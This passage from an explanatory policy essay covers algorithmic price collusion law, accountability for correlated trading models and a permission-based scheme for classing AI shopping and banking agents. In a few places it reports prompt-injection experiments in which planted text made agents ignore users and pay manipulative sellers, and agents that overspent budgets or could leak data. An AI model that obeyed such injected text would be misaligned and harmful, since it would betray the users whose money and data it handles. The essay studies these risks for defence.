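Competition law usually requires an agreement between firms. Clark and Ershov explain that a firm that adopts pricing software independently would therefore not break competition law in most countries, even if prices rose as they would under a cartel. The law is easier to apply when competitors use the same supplier, because that supplier can act as the hub of a cartel.

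The leading case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice sued it in 2024, alleging that landlords shared private data through the software and used its recommendations to align rents. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed not to use competitors' private data when recommending rents. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old.

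Keppo and colleagues think their finding on unequal data supports the theory behind the case. The support is indirect, because they took data away from one seller, while the settlement restricts data for all of RealPage's clients. In the software's favour, Fisher (2025) notes evidence that it makes rents respond faster to market conditions, so they can fall sooner in a downturn.

New York and California have since changed their laws. New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, bans landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that pools data from several owners. California's, which took effect in January 2026, covers all industries. It forbids using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. It also lets plaintiffs bring a case with less initial evidence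 of an agreement.

Both laws depend on competitors sharing software, so neither clearly covers sellers whose separate systems learn to keep prices high, as the programs did in Calvano's simulations. For such cases, Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test algorithms in simulated markets and flag those that punish price cuts. The test would need care, because a competitive seller also lowers its price when a rival does. It would be more suspicious if a program cut its price sharply and then returned to the old high price together with its rival.

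### Who answers when no single firm did wrong?

If one of the 100 correlated firms left the market, the total variation would fall by only about £0.7 million, or 1%, so each firm can truthfully say its own model made almost no difference. In pricing, it may not be clear which firm a regulator should pursue. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini raised prices the most but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers that followed it, so a regulator who pursued the price leader would miss the sellers that gained more.

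Svetlova suggests asking what each participant could reasonably have known. A fund can't know how every rival will trade, but it can ask its supplier how many competitors use the same model. She also proposes an intermediary, such as a professional association, to study how algorithms interact and to represent people who have no direct way to question the firms. Such a body could gather knowledge that no single firm has, but it could not impose consequences, which accountability also requires.

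When many firms depend on one supplier, the supplier is a better candidate for accountability, because it knows who its clients are and can change the model for all of them. In 2018, Germany's Monopoly Commission, which advises the government, raised the possibility of extending cartel liability to firms that contribute the technical expertise. When separate systems only behave alike, often only the supervisor can see the pattern. It should then have to explain to the public and legislators what it looked for and what it did.

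Supervisors could go further and assign a criticality class to a whole group of systems. They could start with systems that share a supplier, data or training goal, add those whose trades move together under stress, and rate the group by its combined share of the market. Some of the information already exists. Germany, for example, requires trading firms to tag orders with a number that identifies the algorithm behind them. Firms could also record in their inventories which outside model each algorithm relies on.

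The main difficulty is fairness. A small fund's model could be moved to a higher class because other firms bought the same one, and the class could change whenever another firm switched supplier. Supervisors could avoid much of this by leaving each firm's class unchanged and giving the extra duties to the supplier and the largest users. Those duties would be to take part in joint stress tests, report how widely the model is used, and release major updates to a few clients at a time so that a bad one does not reach the whole market at once.

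## How should an AI agent that acts on its own be classed?

To assign a criticality class, an assessor needs to know what a system is for. A credit model scores applicants, so the assessor can ask what happens when a score is wrong. But an AI agent may have no single use. It can compare mortgages, negotiate with a furniture seller and sell shares, and it chooses many of the steps itself.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) describes AI agents as a move from automating one prediction to automating a whole workflow, which runs from gathering information to carrying out a decision.

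An error at one step of a workflow carries over to the next. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time, its errors are independent, and nobody corrects them, it completes the whole job correctly only about 82% of the time. Testing each step separately would make the agent look safer than it is.

The harm an error does depends on what the agent can do. The Financial Stability Board gives the example of an agent that has a minor task but can access sensitive data. An assessor therefore needs to know the agent's permissions as well as its task: the data it can read, the accounts it can use and the actions it can take without asking.

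### What agents do in markets now

Payment companies built much of the infrastructure for shopping agents in 2025. Visa and Mastercard announced ways for agents to pay by card in April. Google followed in September with its Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user digitally signs a record of what the agent may buy. Some marketplaces have resisted outside agents. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, arguing that Perplexity's shopping agent entered customers' accounts without identifying itself as an agent.

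Much of the activity in finance is still at the trial stage. Retail Banker International reports that Hong Kong chose 36 projects, involving 30 financial institutions, from nearly 100 proposals for its expanded AI testing programme. Fintech News Hong Kong, citing Reuters, reports that NatWest, Starling and Lloyds have been talking to the FCA as they prepare to try agents with retail customers.

Alexander and Xiao (*An agentic bank?*, 2026) advise scepticism when banks say they have adopted agents, because there is no clear definition of an agent or way to measure the return on one. In the 2026 UK survey, very few firms had agents that acted with little human involvement, which gives this scepticism some support. Gong expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents working mainly as supervised assistants, monitors and tightly limited tools for carrying out trades.

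### Experiments with buying, bargaining and trading

Microsoft researchers tested how easily sellers can manipulate shopping agents in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Some sellers invented awards or reviews, while others used prompt injection, planting text that tells the agent to ignore its user's instructions. Under the strongest injection, customer agents built on GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent all their payments to the manipulative sellers, while those built on Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. Agents also tended to accept the first offer, so replying quickly gave sellers an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did.

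Honest sellers can influence agents too. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tested AI agents in a mock online shop, randomly varying each product's position, price, rating and labels. The models chose products in certain positions on the page more often, though these positions differed between models. Small changes to a product's description could also raise its sales substantially. If many shoppers use the same agent, one such change could shift a large part of a market's sales.

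In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents bargain with each other over 100 real products. Some buying agents went over the budget in their instructions, and some paid more than the listed price. An agent may therefore overspend if its budget exists only in its instructions.

People may not notice when their agent does badly, so complaints would be a poor way to find this kind of harm. In Anthropic's Project Deal (2026), agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic gave some employees a stronger model than others. The stronger model got better prices, but people with the weaker one rated their deals about as fair as the others did.

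Other agents have lost real money. In Project Vend (2025), Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small office shop for about a month. It sold items below cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and turned about $1,000 into less than $800. Later in 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. After just over two weeks, the best had gained about 22% and the worst had lost more than 60%. Each model had only one trading run, so skill can't be separated from luck, but the results show how fast an agent can lose most of the money it controls.

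All these experiments except Project Deal used models that are now well over a year old, and current models probably make fewer simple mistakes. It is still uncertain how often agents will fail in a real market, because sellers can also use the better models to find descriptions and offers that sway buyers' agents.

### Four levels of permission

In The Asian Banker's *How much authority should banks give AI agents?*, Lee Wan Sie of IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, says that the question with agents is what a system is authorised to do as well as what it produces. Institutions have to define the limits of that authority, and one way is to class agents by permission, from read-only to acting freely.

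Take a household that wants an agent to replace a broken kettle and restock the cupboards:

| Permission | What the agent does | Approvals | Logs | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Compares products and reports back | The user chooses which accounts it may read | Pages visited and data opened | No stored card, and no way to send messages or fill in forms |
| Propose | Fills a basket but cannot pay | The user approves the seller, items, total price and return terms | The basket as the user saw it | The approval lapses if anything in the basket changes |
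| Act under a spending limit | Buys items up to £60 each and £150 a week | The user approves the limits in advance, and any purchase outside them | The user's instruction, the basket, the payment and the receipt | The card issuer blocks payments above the limits |
| Act freely | Buys anything from any seller | The user approves only the goal | As above, plus every tool used and change of plan | The card's credit limit, and an automatic stop for unusual spending |

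The class should depend on what the agent is able to do, regardless of its instructions. If the household tells the agent to spend no more than £60 but gives it a card with a £3,000 credit limit, the agent belongs in the last row. Knight Capital's limit likewise failed because nothing enforced it.

A working limit makes the possible loss easy to estimate. If *D* is the most the agent can spend in a week and *t* is the number of weeks before the user notices a problem, the loss before refunds is at most *D* × *t*. With a £150 weekly limit and a user who only reads monthly statements, the maximum loss is about £650. Instant notifications could reduce it to £150 or less. An agent with the unrestricted card could spend the full £3,000 in minutes.

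Spending limits have gaps, however. A £10 monthly subscription with a two-year contract passes a £60 limit but commits the household to £240, so the limit should apply to the total commitment. A spending limit also doesn't protect data. An agent that can read the user's email and fill in web forms could follow a hidden instruction to copy private details into a form, even if it has no payment card, so classing it as read only would be a mistake.

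Approvals can also fail, because a user who has to approve 30 baskets a week may stop reading them, as Citigroup's trader apparently did with the 711 warnings. It may be safer to let the agent buy washing-up liquid within a tight limit without asking, and to require approval only for unusual or expensive purchases.

#### Why the task still matters

An agent's class has to depend on its task as well as its permissions. An agent with a £60 limit that orders the wrong kettle causes a nuisance, but one with the same limit that orders the wrong medicine could do serious harm. A firm could rate the task and the permissions separately and use the higher rating, as the bank in the earlier example did with materiality and inherent risk, so that a low rating on one would not offset a high rating on the other.

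The rating should also cover everything the agent can reach through other agents. Suppose one agent reads sellers' pages but can't make payments, and passes its recommendation to a second agent that pays. A seller who misleads the first agent can get money from the second. An assessor who looked at each agent separately would miss that together they can read untrusted text and spend money.

The agent's supplier has more exposure than any user. If a million households each set a £150 weekly limit, a faulty update could cause £150 million of unwanted purchases in a week. The supplier's system should therefore be in a higher class than one household's use of it.

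### How authorities are responding

US bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 model guidance and promised a request for information on how banks use AI. This gives the regulators time to learn, but meanwhile each bank has to decide for itself how to class an agent.

Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), has asked more specific questions. On 2 November 2026 it launched Project SAGE, which will study how a firm can confirm which agent is acting and what permissions it has, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026). The agents could be used for personal shopping, corporate procurement and payments between machines.

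The HKMA published a discussion paper on banks' use of agents the same day. 金融界's *香港金管局公布四项金融科技措施 涵盖AI代理及跨境支付等* (2026) reports that the HKMA is asking how banks should govern agents, who should be responsible for them, whether to create a central register of trusted agents, and how to develop "Know Your Agent" standards. The name resembles banks' existing "know your customer" checks. According to Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, the paper sets out preliminary views and creates no new duties, but proposes telling customers about agents, offering human help and review, and keeping actions traceable.

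A merchant could use a register to check which bank backs an agent and how much the agent may spend. The register would give little information about whether the agent can resist a manipulative seller, and it would go out of date whenever a bank changed the agent's permissions. Lai (2026), in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI*, reports that the industry welcomed the paper but that smaller banks could find model governance difficult.

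Contestability published a response to the HKMA in which Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, shows why traceability needs detail. In Thornhill's invented example, a loan requires a monthly income of HK$30,000. The applicant earns HK$24,000 in salary and HK$6,000 from a services contract, but the bank's agent mistakes the contract payments for transfers between her own accounts and refuses the loan. Because the refusal lists the excluded payments, she can explain them and a reviewer can correct the error. In a second version, the agent correctly applies a rule that excludes such contracts, and the applicant wants to know why the rule exists. The reason can't be found in any log of the agent's actions, so the bank needs someone who can explain the policy.

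Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC, is also working on guidance. In September its chief executive said it was considering whether firms needed help applying existing principles to agents, according to 香港中通社's *香港金管局參與開發AI工具包 料明年推出* (2026). By November it planned to issue principles-based guidance that preserves human accountability and oversight throughout the workflow, Srinivasan (2026) reports in *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption*.

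Singapore's approach is closest to classing agents by what they are permitted to do. In January 2026, IMDA published a voluntary framework for agents that advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data access before deploying it.

### Who pays for a mistaken purchase?

If the household's agent orders a £55 commercial urn instead of a kettle, the household can often send it back, since shoppers in the UK and EU can cancel most online purchases within 14 days. They may have to pay the return postage, and the right to cancel does not cover things like hotel bookings for set dates, perishable food or made-to-order goods.

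If the household can't return the item, who should pay depends on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Who has the strongest case for paying | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The user gave a vague or wrong instruction | The user | The agent could perhaps have asked a question first |
| The agent misread a clear instruction | The agent's provider | Its terms may exclude liability |
| The seller misled the agent | The merchant | Someone has to preserve the page that the agent saw |
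| The payment exceeded a limit that the card issuer had agreed to enforce | The card issuer or payment network | The contract has to make the limit binding |

Payment law was not written for the case in the second row. UK banks must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer usually bears at most £35 of the loss. But a user who let the agent pay has arguably authorised the payment, even if the agent chose the wrong item. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for the price of an unwanted purchase.

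Courts have some experience with software that makes bad deals. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange, led to trades in which the firm B2C2 sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, but in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that it had no right to do so. B2C2's software followed fixed rules, so the court asked what its programmer had known, and found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake. That test is hard to apply to an agent that works out its own bargaining strategy.

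Where the law is unclear, it makes sense to place the cost of a mistake on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. If one purchase in 200 is wrong and each mistake costs £40, mistakes cost 20p per purchase. An extra check that costs the provider 5p per purchase and halves the error rate is worth adding, because it saves 10p. But a provider that never pays for mistakes has little reason to add it. If the provider paid for every mistake, users would have less reason to give clear instructions or set sensible limits, so leaving them a small share of the loss may work better.

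Users also need their money back before the four companies settle who was at fault. The card issuer could refund the user first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault, much as it does in other card disputes. This depends on the logs in the table above, because a signed instruction, the basket and a copy of the seller's page would usually show whether the user, the agent or the merchant made the mistake.

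### Do agents need a class of their own?

Many officials think existing rules are enough as long as a firm remains responsible. Hong Kong's Financial Secretary, Paul Chan, said in November that agents may carry out tasks but regulatory responsibility stays with the financial institution, according to Now財經台's *【金融科技周】陳茂波:金融機構需承擔AI代理監管責任*. Earlier in the year, an HKMA enforcement official said it would never accept a bank's excuse that the machine caused a control failure, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026). Outside finance, a Canadian tribunal likewise held Air Canada responsible in 2024 for wrong advice its website chatbot gave about fares.

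This argument is strong when a bank runs the agent, because the customer and the supervisor both know whom to question. It is weaker for a shopping agent that the user chose. The company behind that agent may not be a financial firm, in which case no financial supervisor would check its controls. Assigning responsibility also doesn't establish in advance how much control a bank needs, which is the purpose of a class.

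Supporters of a separate class for agents can point to prompt injection and to permissions that change between tasks, which a class based on a model's single fixed use wasn't designed to cover. But firms can't agree on what counts as an agent. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) excludes algorithms that execute fixed strategies, while a software vendor may call almost any chatbot an agent. A single class would also group a tool that compares kettles with one that can empty a bank account.

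Adding a permission rating to existing schemes avoids most of these problems. It would apply to any software that can spend money, change records or make commitments, whatever its maker calls it. Legislators would still have to decide who supervises the companies that supply agents directly to consumers.
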